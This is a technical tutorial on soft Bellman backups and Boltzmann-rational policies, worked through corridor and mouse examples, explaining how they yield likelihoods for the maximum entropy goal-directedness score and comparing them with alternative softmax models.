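# Soft Bellman backups for computing the likelihood of Boltzmann-rational policies in finite Markov decision processes

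## What is a goal-directedness score, and where does a policy's likelihood come in?

A soft Bellman backup is one step in calculating how a model agent would act if it pursued a given reward imperfectly. The better an action is, the more likely the agent is to take it. Researchers call such an agent Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution in statistical physics in which probability falls exponentially with energy. Economists use the calculation to infer what people want from their choices, and machine learning researchers use it to infer a reward from demonstrations. More recently, researchers have used it to measure the evidence that a system is pursuing a particular reward. The better a model agent with that reward predicts the system's actions, the stronger the evidence.

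A goal-directedness score is the log-likelihood of a system's actions under a model agent's policy, minus their log-likelihood under random guessing. Soft Bellman backups compute the probabilities this requires, which are the model agent's probabilities for every action in each state the system encounters.

### Decision processes and policies

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a walker in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, can step left or right. A step into an end wall leaves the walker in the same cell. Any step that ends in cell 3 earns a reward of 1, including a step into the wall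 from cell 3, and every other step earns 0.

An MDP also needs a rule for adding up rewards over time. The horizon T is the number of decisions before the process stops. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The return is the sum of the rewards after any discounting. A walker who starts in cell 1 with T = 2 and steps right twice earns 0 and then 1, so the return is 1 without discounting and 0.9 with γ = 0.9. If the process never stops, a γ below 1 keeps the return finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

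A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. For example, a policy might step right with probability 0.8 in every cell. With a finite horizon, the probabilities may also depend on the time step, because the best action can change as time runs out. A walker in cell 1 with two steps left can reach the reward only by stepping right, but with one step left it can't earn anything either way, so it has no reason to prefer right. With an infinite horizon, the future from a given state looks the same at every time step, so the probabilities need only depend on the state. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use time-dependent policies for finite horizons and fixed ones for infinite horizons.

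### Entropy and log-likelihood

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For actions with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69 nats; an 80–20 choice has 0.50; a certain choice has 0. The entropy of a whole policy is the sum over time steps of the entropy of each choice, averaged over the states the policy visits. Randomness in the environment, such as an icy corridor that sometimes carries the walker a cell too far, adds nothing directly, though it can change which states the walker visits.

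Log-likelihood measures how well one policy predicts another. To compute it, we run the policy under test, take the logarithm of the probability that the model policy gave to each action taken, add these up over the run, and average over runs. For example, if the model policy steps right with probability 0.8, a walker who goes right twice gets log 0.8 + log 0.8 = −0.45 nats, and one who goes right and then left gets log 0.8 + log 0.2 = −1.83. Values closer to zero mean better prediction. If the model policy gives probability zero to an action that the tested policy sometimes takes, the log-likelihood is minus infinity, however good the other predictions were.

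Strictly, the probability of a run also includes the chance of its starting state and of each transition. Those factors are the same for every model policy in the same MDP, so they cancel in any comparison between these policies and can be left out.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). By this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a reward to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it is pursuing that reward.

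The hypothesis makes no predictions until we specify a model of the agent. A perfect optimiser is unsuitable because a single suboptimal action by the real system would make the log-likelihood minus infinity, and an agent that makes mistakes can still have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence. For each attainable expected return, they take the highest-entropy policy that achieves it. This fixes how well the agent does and assumes nothing else, so the rest of its behaviour is as random as possible.

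In an MDP these policies form a family with a single dial, the inverse temperature β. At β = 0 the model agent chooses uniformly at random. As β grows it favours better actions more sharply, and in the limit it takes only the best. Negative values favour worse actions. Writing π_β for the member of the family at β, and |A| for the number of actions, the score of a policy π for a known reward is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

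The expectation is over the states and actions that π produces. The first term is the log-likelihood of π under the model agent, and the second is its log-likelihood under a uniformly random policy. Without subtracting the second term, a choice among a hundred actions would look less goal-directed than a choice between two, because it is harder to guess.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score lies between 0 and Σ_t log |A|, the sum over decisions of the logarithm of the number of actions. The score can't be negative because the family includes the uniform baseline, at β = 0, so its best member does at least as well as the baseline. The upper bound holds because the baseline's log-likelihood is −Σ_t log |A| and no log-probability exceeds zero. A uniformly random policy scores 0. A policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one, since the score doesn't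 depend on the sign of β. If two actions tie for best, the model agent splits its probability between them, so a system that always takes the same one scores below the maximum.

The maximum score rises with the length of the task. One choice between two actions allows at most 0.69 nats, and ten such choices allow at most 6.93. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task can provide more evidence. Raw scores from tasks of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

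### A mouse with one decision

The paper's running example has a single decision. A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and moves towards it or away from it. The utility (the paper's word for the reward) is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

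With one decision, we can find the highest-entropy policy for a given expected utility by maximising entropy plus β times expected utility, subject to the probabilities summing to one. This gives log π(a) = β u(a) + constant, where u(a) is the utility of action a. The probabilities are therefore proportional to exp(β u(a)), a rule known as the softmax. In the mouse example, the model agent moves towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The table shows this prediction for several values of β, with its score against the real mouse.

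| β | Model's probability of moving towards the cheese | Expected log-probability (nats) | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.513 | 0.180 |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.527 | 0.166 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.818 | −0.125 |

The best prediction comes at β = log 2, where the model agent's probabilities match the mouse's exactly. The expected log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for chance, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the full 0.69, with β at infinity. The last row shows the price of overconfidence: at β = 2 the model agent expects almost no mistakes, and the mouse makes enough of them that a coin would have predicted it better. (Anyone checking the arithmetic against the paper should know that it labels the best model policy with 0.8, where its own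 notation calls for the expected utility, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.)

Taking the best β also makes the units of the reward irrelevant. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always reaches the cheese would get an expected log-probability of −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of +2 and −2, even though the mouse behaves the same way in both cases. With β free, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

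A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, at β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because, they argue, consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. They note that such cases could be given a minus sign. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, behaves with perfect regularity but finds the cheese only half the time. No β predicts its moves better than a coin flip, so its score for the cheese is 0. If the reward is instead for ending up on the left, the same mouse scores 0.69.

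So the score describes a system paired with a reward. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models. This seems right as a description of MEG, and it is more or less part of Dennett's starting point. The criticism applies to anyone who treats a low score as proof that a system has no goals. MacDermott and colleagues instead treat a low score for the rewards tried as a lack of evidence, since the system may be pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

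In practice, an observer may have recorded runs of the system but not its policy. The observer then replaces the expectation in the formula with an average over those runs. MacDermott and colleagues call the resulting estimate unbiased, which is true for any fixed β but not when β is chosen to fit the data. For example, if the observer records a single move by a mouse that chooses its moves by coin toss, some extreme β will predict that move perfectly and give a score of 0.69, although the true score is 0. The error shrinks as more runs are recorded.

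### From one decision to several

A softmax was enough for the mouse because each action had a known utility. In the corridor, the actions' utilities aren't given. When the walker is in cell 1 with two steps to go, neither first step earns anything, so a softmax over immediate rewards would give left and right equal probability at every β. Stepping right is better because it puts the walker in cell 2, one step from the reward, while stepping left wastes the move.

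The value of standing in cell 2 with one step left depends on what the model agent does next. The expected reward is 1 if it is sure to step right and 1/2 if it chooses at random. At β = log 2, it steps right with probability 2/3, so the expected reward is 2/3. The model agent is as imperfect in its second choice as in its first, so the value of an action now depends on how it will choose later.

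An action's value depends on later choices but not on earlier ones, so the calculation can work backwards from the last choice. That choice is an ordinary softmax, since nothing follows it. Its probabilities determine the values of the actions one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Working backwards visits each state once per time step and avoids listing every possible future. As Gleave and Toyer point out, the number of futures grows exponentially with the horizon, and twenty decisions between two actions already make more than a million sequences. Each backward update is a soft Bellman backup, which replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary method for finding optimal policies with a smooth substitute, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

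The recursion has two origins. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived it by looking for the most random policy that matches observed behaviour on chosen features, and MEG adapts their framework. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, had already reached the same equations by assuming instead that the maintenance superintendent of a Wisconsin bus company chose optimally every month but acted partly on information that the economist could not see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models yield the same policy when the random terms are suitably scaled, so data on states and actions cannot distinguish them.

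## How does a soft Bellman backup turn rewards into action probabilities?

A soft Bellman backup models an agent that receives the reward plus a bonus of 1/β for each nat of entropy in its choices. A larger β makes the bonus smaller, so the agent favours better actions more strongly.

This agent belongs to the family that MEG requires. If a policy maximises expected return plus entropy/β, no other policy with the same expected return can have more entropy, since that policy would have a higher total. MacDermott and colleagues also prove the converse for finite-horizon MDPs. Each attainable expected return has exactly one highest-entropy policy, and some β, possibly negative or infinite, produces it.

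### A single choice

Take a state in which action a is worth x_a to the agent, and let p_a be the probability of choosing it. To allow for negative β, we multiply the objective by β and maximise β Σ p_a x_a + H(p), where H is the entropy. Let Z = Σ exp(βx_a), and let q_a = exp(βx_a)/Z be the softmax probabilities. Then βx_a = log q_a + log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

β Σ p_a x_a + H(p) = log Z − Σ p_a log(p_a/q_a).

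The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The agent therefore maximises the objective by choosing p = q, the softmax policy, and the maximum is log Z. Dividing by β gives the value of the state, the log-sum-exp (1/β) log Σ exp(βx_a).

For example, suppose β = 1 and two actions are worth 0 and 1. The softmax gives them probabilities 0.269 and 0.731. The expected reward is 0.731 and the entropy is 0.582, which add up to 1.313, or log(1 + e).

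For positive β, a state's value is at least that of its best action and exceeds it by at most log |A|/β. The excess is largest when all actions tie. For example, two actions that each earn nothing give the state a value of log 2 ≈ 0.693 at β = 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, interprets the entropy bonus as an option premium, the worth of being able to choose instead of having an outcome imposed. The bonus makes the model agent as random as its level of return allows, and we can use it to compute a likelihood without believing that any real system values choice in this way. It also has side effects, one of which appears when episodes end early.

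### Working backwards

With several decisions, the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards and bonuses over all of them, and we solve for its choices backwards from the last one. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the state it leads to:

Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s').

This is an ordinary single choice with x_a = Q_t(s,a), so the value and policy are

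V_t(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_t(s,a)),

π_t(a|s) = exp(β (Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))).

The recursion starts from V_T = 0, since no reward follows the last decision. If γ is below 1, it discounts later entropy along with later reward, as in Gleave and Toyer's definition. As β grows, the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum and the recursion becomes ordinary value iteration.

At β = 0 these formulas break down. The problem goes beyond a division by zero that a limit would repair, because V itself grows without bound as β approaches 0. MacDermott and colleagues handle the case separately by defining the policy there to be uniform. A simpler remedy is to compute the scaled soft value W = βV directly:

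1. Set W_T(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For t = T − 1 down to 0, compute u_t(s,a) = β r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) W_{t+1}(s') for every state and action.
3. Set W_t(s) = log Σ_a exp(u_t(s,a)).
4. Set log π_t(a|s) = u_t(s,a) − W_t(s).

Steps 2 and 3 are the soft Bellman backup, and step 4 gives the log-probabilities that the likelihood needs. At β = 0 the rewards have no effect, W is the same in every state, and the policy is uniform. A negative β gives larger exponents to actions with lower rewards, with no change to the code. In the V and Q form, a negative β would turn the log-sum-exp into a smooth minimum.

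In the scaled form, β and the reward enter the calculation only as a product, so the reward's units don't matter when β is a free parameter.

### The corridor in full

The walker starts in cell 1 of the three-cell corridor with two decisions to make. Only steps that end in cell 3 earn the reward of 1. We take β = 1 and γ = 1.

We begin with the last decision. In cell 1 both steps give a reward of 0, so both exponents are 0, W = log 2 = 0.693, and the agent steps right with probability 1/2. In cell 2 a step right gives a reward of 1 and a step left gives 0, so W = log(e + 1) = 1.313, and the agent steps right with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. W and the probability of stepping right are the same in cell 3 as in cell 2, because stepping into the wall also gives a reward of 1.

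One decision earlier, the walker is in cell 1. Neither action earns an immediate reward, so each exponent is the value of the cell the action leads to, which is log 2 = 0.693 for staying in cell 1 and log(e + 1) = 1.313 for moving to cell 2. This gives W = log(2 + e + 1) = log(e + 3) = 1.744, and the walker steps right with probability (e + 1)/(e + 3) = 0.650. The table gives the results for every cell.

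| Cell | W, one decision left | Probability of right | W, two decisions left | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1.744 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 2.494 | 0.835 |
| 3 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 2.627 | 0.731 |

The agent is less reliable on its first move from cell 1 than on its last move from cell 2, although the reward depends on both. The exponents on the first move differ by only 0.620 because the agent may still make a mistake after reaching cell 2, and because staying in cell 1 leaves it a choice between two unrewarded actions, which has a soft value of 0.693.

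At β = 1, an observed walker who steps right twice has a log-likelihood of log 0.650 + log 0.731 = −0.744. This is 0.643 nats higher than the −1.386 they would get if each step had probability 0.5.

In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the recursion, the reward depends only on the agent's current state, so in the corridor the reward for reaching cell 3 on the second move arrives at a third time step. The agent makes another decision at that step, but it affects nothing. This extra decision adds log 2 to every W and leaves the score unchanged. It also raises the theoretical maximum to 3 log 2, which no policy can then reach.

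### Log-probabilities along a path

The corridor's log-likelihood has a shorter derivation: −0.744 is also 1 − 1.744, the return minus W at the start. To see why, write out step 4 of the algorithm for γ = 1 and deterministic transitions:

log π_t(a_t|s_t) = β r_t + W_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − W_t(s_t).

When we add these up over a path, each W enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. W_T is zero, so

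Σ_t log π_t(a_t|s_t) = β × return − W_0(s_0).

The probability of a whole sequence of actions is therefore exp(β × return)/exp(W_0(s_0)). These probabilities sum to one, so exp(W_0(s_0)) must be the sum of exp(β × return) over all four action sequences in the corridor.

| Moves from cell 1 | Return | Weight exp(return) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | e | 0.475 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
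| Left, right | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
| Left, left | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |

The weights add up to e + 3, which matches the backup. The backup computes this sum without listing the sequences because exp(W) obeys a linear recursion when transitions are deterministic. In this recursion, exp(W_t(s)) is the sum over actions of exp(β r(s,a)) times exp(W_{t+1}(s')). *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) derives the continuous version, with an integral in place of the sum. In the corridor, each backup multiplies the vector of exp(W) values by the same 3 × 3 matrix.

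As β goes to minus infinity, the weight of right-right vanishes and the other three sequences get probability 1/3 each. Only one of the three begins with right, so the first move is right with probability 1/3. In their proof, MacDermott and colleagues describe the limiting policy as choosing uniformly among tied actions, which would make this probability 1/2. Their description is correct for the last decision but not for earlier ones. An even split on the first move gives a total entropy of 1.040 nats, while the 1/3–2/3 split gives log 3 = 1.099 nats, so the even split doesn't maximize entropy among the worst policies. An implementation that handles infinite β as a special case should therefore weight tied actions by the number of tied continuations (in a deterministic MDP), or use a finite β of large magnitude.

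#### Random transitions

With random transitions, step 4 contains the average of W over possible next states, while the path visits only one of them. Call the difference between the W of the actual next state and this average the luck of the transition. Each log-probability is then β r_t + W_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − W_t(s_t) − luck_t, and the sum along a path is β × return − W_0(s_0) minus the total luck. After any given state and action, the luck averages zero, whatever policy chose the action. Taking expectations over the policy π being scored, we get

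E_π[Σ_t log π_t(a_t|s_t)] = β E_π[return] − E[W_0(s_0)].

For example, suppose cell 1 is icy, and a step right from there leaves the walker in place with probability 0.2. The exponent for stepping right on the first move falls to 0.8 × 1.313 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 1.189. W at the start becomes 1.665, and the walker steps right with probability 0.622. A walker who always steps right gets a log-likelihood of −0.789 when the first step succeeds and −1.169 when it fails. The return minus W is −0.665 after a success and −1.665 after a failure, so it differs from the log-likelihood in both cases. The two averages are equal, since the expected log-likelihood is 0.8 × (−0.789) + 0.2 × (−1.169) = −0.865 and the expected return minus W is 0.8 − 1.665 = −0.865.

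With T decisions and the same |A| actions in every state, the score becomes

MEG(π) = max over β of { β E_π[return] − E[W_0(s_0)] + T log |A| }.

For a known reward, the score thus depends on the policy only through its expected return. One walker in the ice-free corridor might toss a coin once, then step either right twice or left twice. Another might always step right first and toss a coin for the second move. Each has a one-in-two chance of earning 1, so both score 0.144 nats at β = log 3, even though they behave differently.

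This shortcut has two limits. First, Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation requires the next states in the data to follow the true transition probabilities. In a finite set of recorded runs they do so only approximately, so the total luck may not average out, and it is safer to add up the log-probabilities directly. Second, the shortcut requires γ = 1. With discounting, the values cancel if we weight the log-probability at step t by γ^t. Gleave and Toyer call this weighted sum the discounted likelihood. In expectation, it equals β times the discounted return, minus W at the start. The unweighted sum has an extra term, −(1 − γ) times the sum of W over the states visited after the first. When γ is below 1, the weighted sum is not the log-probability of anything, so a true likelihood requires the unweighted sum, including the extra term.

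### Why the average over next states stays outside the exponential

The backup averages W over next states and then exponentiates the result. Exponentiating first would replace E[W(s')] with log E[exp(W(s'))], which describes a different agent when transitions are random. The two expressions are equal when there is only one possible next state.

The altered backup is easy to derive by accident. Under deterministic transitions, a path's probability is proportional to exp(β × return). To extend this to random transitions, one might multiply by the probability of each transition and normalise. Summing these path weights backwards in time gives log E[exp(W(s'))]. One can also reach the altered backup through probabilistic inference, by assuming that the agent succeeded, with success more likely at higher rewards, and inferring which actions it took. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*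 (2026) explains that exact inference updates both the actions and the transitions, and shifts the transitions towards favourable outcomes.

The identity from the single-choice derivation shows what is wrong with this. If we apply it to next states, with the true transition probabilities P in place of a uniform starting point, we get

log E_P[exp(W)] = max over q of { E_q[W] − KL(q‖P) }.

An agent with this backup acts as if it could choose its own distribution q over next states, with a penalty for how far q departs from the real one. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) derives this equivalence for both signs of the risk parameter β. In the scaled form, one formula covers both signs, since an agent with negative β seeks low rewards and chooses q to make them more likely.

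In the icy corridor the error is small. For stepping right, the exponent rises from 1.189 to 1.216 and the probability from 0.622 to 0.628. The error becomes serious when one outcome is much worse than the others. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) notes that a single very good outcome can dominate the altered backup even when the likely alternatives are terrible.

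Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an example called RiskyPath, which they simplified from Ziebart's thesis. From the start, an agent can take a safe route that passes through one intermediate state and always reaches the goal, for a reward of 1. Or it can try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. Suppose the agent's only choice is the one at the start, each reward comes once, on arrival, and γ = 1. With β = 1, the two backups compare as follows:

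| | Exponent for the safe route | Exponent for the shortcut | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outside the exponential | 1 | −49.5 | about 10⁻²² |
| Average inside the exponential | 1 | 1 − log 2 = 0.307 | 1/3 |

The −100 has almost no effect on the bottom row, because the agent is treated as if it could choose to land on the goal, for a penalty of log 2, and ignore the other outcome. Raising β doesn't help, because the probability stays at 1/3.

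Discounting makes the problem worse because the safe route takes one step longer, which reduces its reward to γ. Gleave and Toyer observe that with a small enough γ, the altered model prefers the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return. At β = 1, this happens when γ is below 0.31. At β = 20 and γ = 0.9, the altered model takes the shortcut with probability 0.79, and this probability approaches 1 as β increases further.

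Such an error would carry over into a goal-directedness score. With γ = 1, a system that always takes the safe route should get the full score of log 2 = 0.69. Under the altered backup, the safe route's probability never exceeds 2/3, so the score can't exceed log(4/3) = 0.29. The same misspecification can also corrupt an inferred reward, because an algorithm that mishandles random transitions may wrongly infer that the demonstrator's reward favours the risky path. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, includes a version of RiskyPath to test for this.

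The choice between the backups also follows from which entropy we maximise. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a whole path into the entropy of the agent's choices, called causal entropy, and the entropy of the transitions. An agent that maximises the sum gets a bonus for entering unpredictable parts of the environment, whereas MEG uses only the causal entropy. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) explains that a distribution over paths is achievable only if it factors into a policy and the true transition probabilities, and the most random distribution may not. Holding the transitions at their true values and optimising only the policy solves this problem and recovers the average of W.

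*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) places both backups in a larger family, with one parameter for the agent's moves and another for the environment's. When the two are equal, the agent treats the environment's move as one of its own. As the environment's parameter goes to zero, the log-average-exponential becomes a plain average. The soft Bellman backup therefore uses β for the agent and zero for the environment. Pitis defends this combination on normative grounds, applying standard expected-utility axioms to chance, where the outcome is imposed on the agent, and a separate set of axioms to choice. For our purpose, it is enough that the system whose actions we want to predict has no control over the environment's randomness, so our model shouldn't give it any.

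### When an episode ends early

Many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal. If the agent gets there with time steps remaining, the recursion still needs a value for the goal state, and the obvious choices for this value give different action probabilities.

Take the walker in cell 2 with two decisions left and β = 1. A step left earns nothing and leads to cell 1, where one idle choice remains, so its exponent is log 2 = 0.693. The exponent for stepping right depends on what happens in cell 3:

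| Treatment of cell 3 | Exponent for stepping right | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|
| The walker continues and can earn more | 1 + 1.313 | 0.835 |
| The reward comes once, then two dummy actions with no effect | 1 + 0.693 | 0.731 |
| The episode ends with value 0 | 1 | 0.576 |

The top row is the original corridor. In the other two rows, the walker earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing afterwards, so the rewards are identical and the difference comes entirely from the entropy bonus. With dummy actions, the walker still makes a meaningless choice at the goal and earns log 2 for it. If the episode ends instead, the walker loses that bonus by arriving early, so it is less inclined to finish. Ending an episode with value 0 is equivalent to moving the walker into a state with only one action and no reward, because log 1 = 0.

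This reluctance persists at β = 0. When the episode ends at the goal, the scaled recursion gives stepping right a probability of 1/3, because it spreads probability evenly over three sequences: right, left-left and left-right. The agent no longer chooses uniformly between left and right, so the argument that MEG can't be negative fails. For example, if the walker starts in cell 2 with three decisions, the model's probability of stepping right first is e^β/(2e^β + 3), which is below 1/2 at every finite β. A walker that tosses a coin for every move then gets a best score of −0.12, when it should get 0.

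Early endings also make the score sensitive to a constant added to every reward. With a fixed number of decisions, adding 1 to each reward raises every return by the same amount and leaves the action probabilities unchanged. If the episode ends at the goal, a longer path collects the extra reward more often. In the bottom row of the table, adding 1 to each reward lowers the probability of stepping right from 0.576 to 1/3. Gleave and Toyer report a related effect from the literature on learning rewards. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose episodes end when it falls, a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour, so an algorithm can look successful there without having learned anything about the task.

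Published algorithms differ on this point. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) assumes that an agent stops acting only in a terminal state. Its algorithm gives terminal states a value of 0 and all others an initial value of minus infinity, and each backup then spreads finite values outwards from the terminal states. Any path that hasn't reached a terminal state gets probability zero. After two backups, the walker in cell 2 would step right with certainty, because no other sequence of actions reaches the goal within two steps. The assumption is sensible for Heim's example of ships that all arrive at a port, but poor for scoring a system that may fail, because a single failed run would make the log-likelihood minus infinity.

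Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes for comparing algorithms, and these also suit MEG. The evaluator runs every episode to the horizon and treats the goal as an ordinary state with the usual number of actions, none of which has any effect. The model agent chooses uniformly among these dummy actions at every β, so the actions themselves add nothing to the score. At β = 0, the model agent's policy is again uniform.

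## Do other ways of softening a policy give the same likelihood?

Researchers use the name "Boltzmann" for at least three calculations. Each ends by applying a softmax with inverse temperature β to a set of action values, and for a single decision all three give the same probabilities. With several decisions they disagree, because they put different values on the states an action leads to:

- The **soft backup** values a state at the log-sum-exp of its action values.
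- The **optimal-value softmax** runs ordinary value iteration, which values a state at its best action. It applies the softmax only at the end, to the optimal action values Q*.
- The **averaging backup** values a state at Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), the average of its action values under the softmax policy π, with no entropy bonus.

### The first move in the corridor

When the walker is in cell 1 with two decisions left, the first move depends on what cells 1 and 2 are worth with one decision left. At β = 1 the three calculations give:

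| | Value of cell 1 | Value of cell 2 | Probability of right | Log-likelihood of right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft backup | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.650 | −0.744 |
| Optimal-value softmax | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | −0.627 |
| Averaging backup | 0 | 0.731 | 0.675 | −0.706 |

The optimal-value agent computes its values as if it will always step right from cell 2, but it does so with probability 0.731. The averaging agent accounts for its error rate, so its value for cell 2 is the expected reward from there. The soft agent also accounts for its error rate, but it adds an entropy bonus of 0.582 in cell 2 and 0.693 in cell 1. The larger bonus in cell 1 shrinks the advantage of moving to cell 2 from 0.731 to 0.620.

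The last column doesn't show which model is best, because the same β produces agents of different skill. With β free, a walker who always steps right gets the maximum score of 1.386 under all three. Imperfect walkers do not. Take the two walkers who each have a one-in-two chance of earning the reward, and choose the best β for each entry:

| Walker | Soft backup | Optimal-value softmax | Averaging backup |
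|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin once, then goes right twice or left twice | 0.144 | 0.085 | 0.126 |
| Steps right, then tosses a coin | 0.144 | 0.262 | 0.188 |

The soft backup gives the two walkers equal scores because its score depends only on expected return. The optimal-value softmax in effect counts correct choices. For an agent that will play perfectly afterwards, a wrong step lowers the return by 1, both on the first move and in cell 2. On average, the first walker faces 1.5 such choices and gets 1 right, while the second faces 2 and gets 1.5 right. So the choice of model can change how two systems compare, as well as the size of their scores.

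### Planning once for every β

The optimal-value softmax is convenient. Q* doesn't depend on β, so one planning run serves every β, and the log-probability of an action is

log π(a|s) = β Q*(s,a) − log Σ_a' exp(β Q*(s,a')).

Under the optimal-value softmax, the log-probability of an action is a linear function of β minus a convex one, so it is concave in β. This holds in each state, and therefore for any weighting of states. The soft backup's log-likelihood is concave in β for whole undiscounted runs, but not for every single decision. In the corridor, the log-probability of a first step to the right is log(e^β + 1) − log(e^β + 3), which is convex for β below 0.55. An analyst who has records from only some states can therefore rely on concavity with the optimal-value softmax but not with the soft backup.

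The drawback is that the agent never allows for its own mistakes. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) gives an example. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path then forks. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. In the forest, each branch succeeds with probability 3/4. The reward is the probability of success.

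At β = 1, a runner on the ridge takes the correct branch with probability 0.731, so the forest is slightly better for this runner. The optimal-value softmax still gives the ridge a probability of 0.562, and it makes the ridge more likely than the forest at every positive β. The averaging backup makes the forest more likely until β reaches 1.10, and the soft backup until β reaches 2.44. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that a policy that maximises causal entropy may take suboptimal actions with high probability. Under the optimal-value softmax with positive β, by contrast, an optimal action is always the most likely.

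Negative β causes more problems for the optimal-value softmax. The worst possible runner takes the ridge and then enters the chasm, and the soft backup predicts this as β goes to minus infinity. The optimal-value softmax predicts the forest instead, because it values the ridge by the best outcome possible there. If the MEG formula used this softmax, the worst policy would not get the maximum score that MacDermott and colleagues prove it should get. Their result that multiplying the utility by a negative number leaves the score unchanged would also no longer hold.

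### Why MEG needs the soft backup, and an objection to it

Only the soft backup produces the highest-entropy policies that MEG requires. In the corridor at β = 1, the optimal-value agent has an expected return of 0.534 and an entropy of 1.194 nats. The soft-optimal policy with the same return has an entropy of 1.202 nats. The difference is small here, but it means the optimal-value agent has some structure that its level of success doesn't explain. Scoring this agent's behaviour with its own model gives 0.192, whereas its MEG is 0.184.

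Karwowski and Douglas's original use of the mountain race raises a doubt about the soft backup. Their runner chooses each action according to its chance of success if all later choices are random. The ridge then has a 1/2 chance of success, so the runner takes it with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 3/4) = 0.4. Yet once on the ridge, the runner follows the same rule and picks the correct branch every time. Karwowski and Douglas call such a policy incoherent because its earlier choices don't account for its later ones. They measure incoherence as the KL divergence between a policy and the one computed from its own future returns. Repeatedly recomputing the policy against its own behaviour removes the incoherence within as many rounds as there are decisions, and raises the probability of taking the ridge to 4/7.

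The soft backup gives the same 0.4 if the reward is the logarithm of the success probability and β = 1, and the entropy bonus provides another way to interpret this number. The soft agent expects to choose correctly on the ridge, but it prefers the forest because both branches there are acceptable. The entropy bonus for choosing freely between them is log 2 = 0.69, which is more than the 0.29 the agent loses in reward. The other two calculations give 4/7.

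This is a defect in an agent built to win races. For MEG it seems to be the right behaviour, since the model agent is supposed to be as random as its return allows, and a path with more acceptable continuations permits more randomness. But a system that avoids mistakes without preferring to keep its options open will fit the soft model less well than one might expect.

### The averaging backup can have two answers

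Under the averaging backup, the agent predicts its own behaviour correctly and values only reward, which makes this backup look like the most natural of the three. However, Pitis points out that adding an option can lower the value of a choice. At β = 1, a state with one action worth 1 has value 1, and adding an action worth 0 reduces the value to 0.731. With the log-sum-exp backup, the value rises to 1.313 instead.

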